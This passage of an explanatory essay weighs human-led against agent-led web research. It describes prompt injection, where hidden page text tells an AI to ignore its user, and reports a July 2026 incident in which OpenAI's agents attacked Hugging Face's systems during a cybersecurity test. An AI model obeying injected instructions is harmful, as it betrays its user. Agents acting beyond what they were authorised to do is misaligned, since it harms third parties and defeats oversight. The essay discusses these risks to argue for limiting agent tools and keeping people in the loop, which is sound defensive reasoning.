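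A web page can contain hidden text that tells an AI to ignore its user and do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. In a stepwise relay, the person may still paste that text into the model with everything else, but the relay limits the damage because the model can only suggest a query, which the person can refuse to run. Software that asks for approval before each query gives the same protection with less copying.

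As a different precaution, Belcak and Molchanov's system runs its generated code in an isolated environment without access to the rest of the computer, which they consider essential unless every user is fully trusted. Isolation protects the computer, but it doesn't stop a hostile page from distorting a summary or prompting a misleading query. A stored collection can contain hostile pages too, although its owner can screen pages beforehand.

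Agents with wider access have also done things nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the episode, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. The test was very different from a web search, and the agents could do far more than send queries, but the incident supports limiting what an agent's tools can do, with or without a person in the loop. An agent that can only send text to a search engine and read the results has far fewer ways to affect anything else than one that can run code and open any address.

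Another argument for human-led search doesn't depend on these risks. Ye and colleagues argue that people refine what they want to know while they research, and that an agent working alone can't draw on their expertise when it matters. They cite a long-standing warning that people who only watch an automated system lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. Someone who reads the results as they arrive is also better placed to notice that the question was wrong.

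Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in agents freeing people from the laborious steps. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a person can follow a search closely without carrying it out. One participant in the InterDeepResearch study, who was looking for jobs, traced a promising lead back to a small study-abroad forum he had never thought of as a source. The agent's search had turned up the forum, and he went on to find more leads there.
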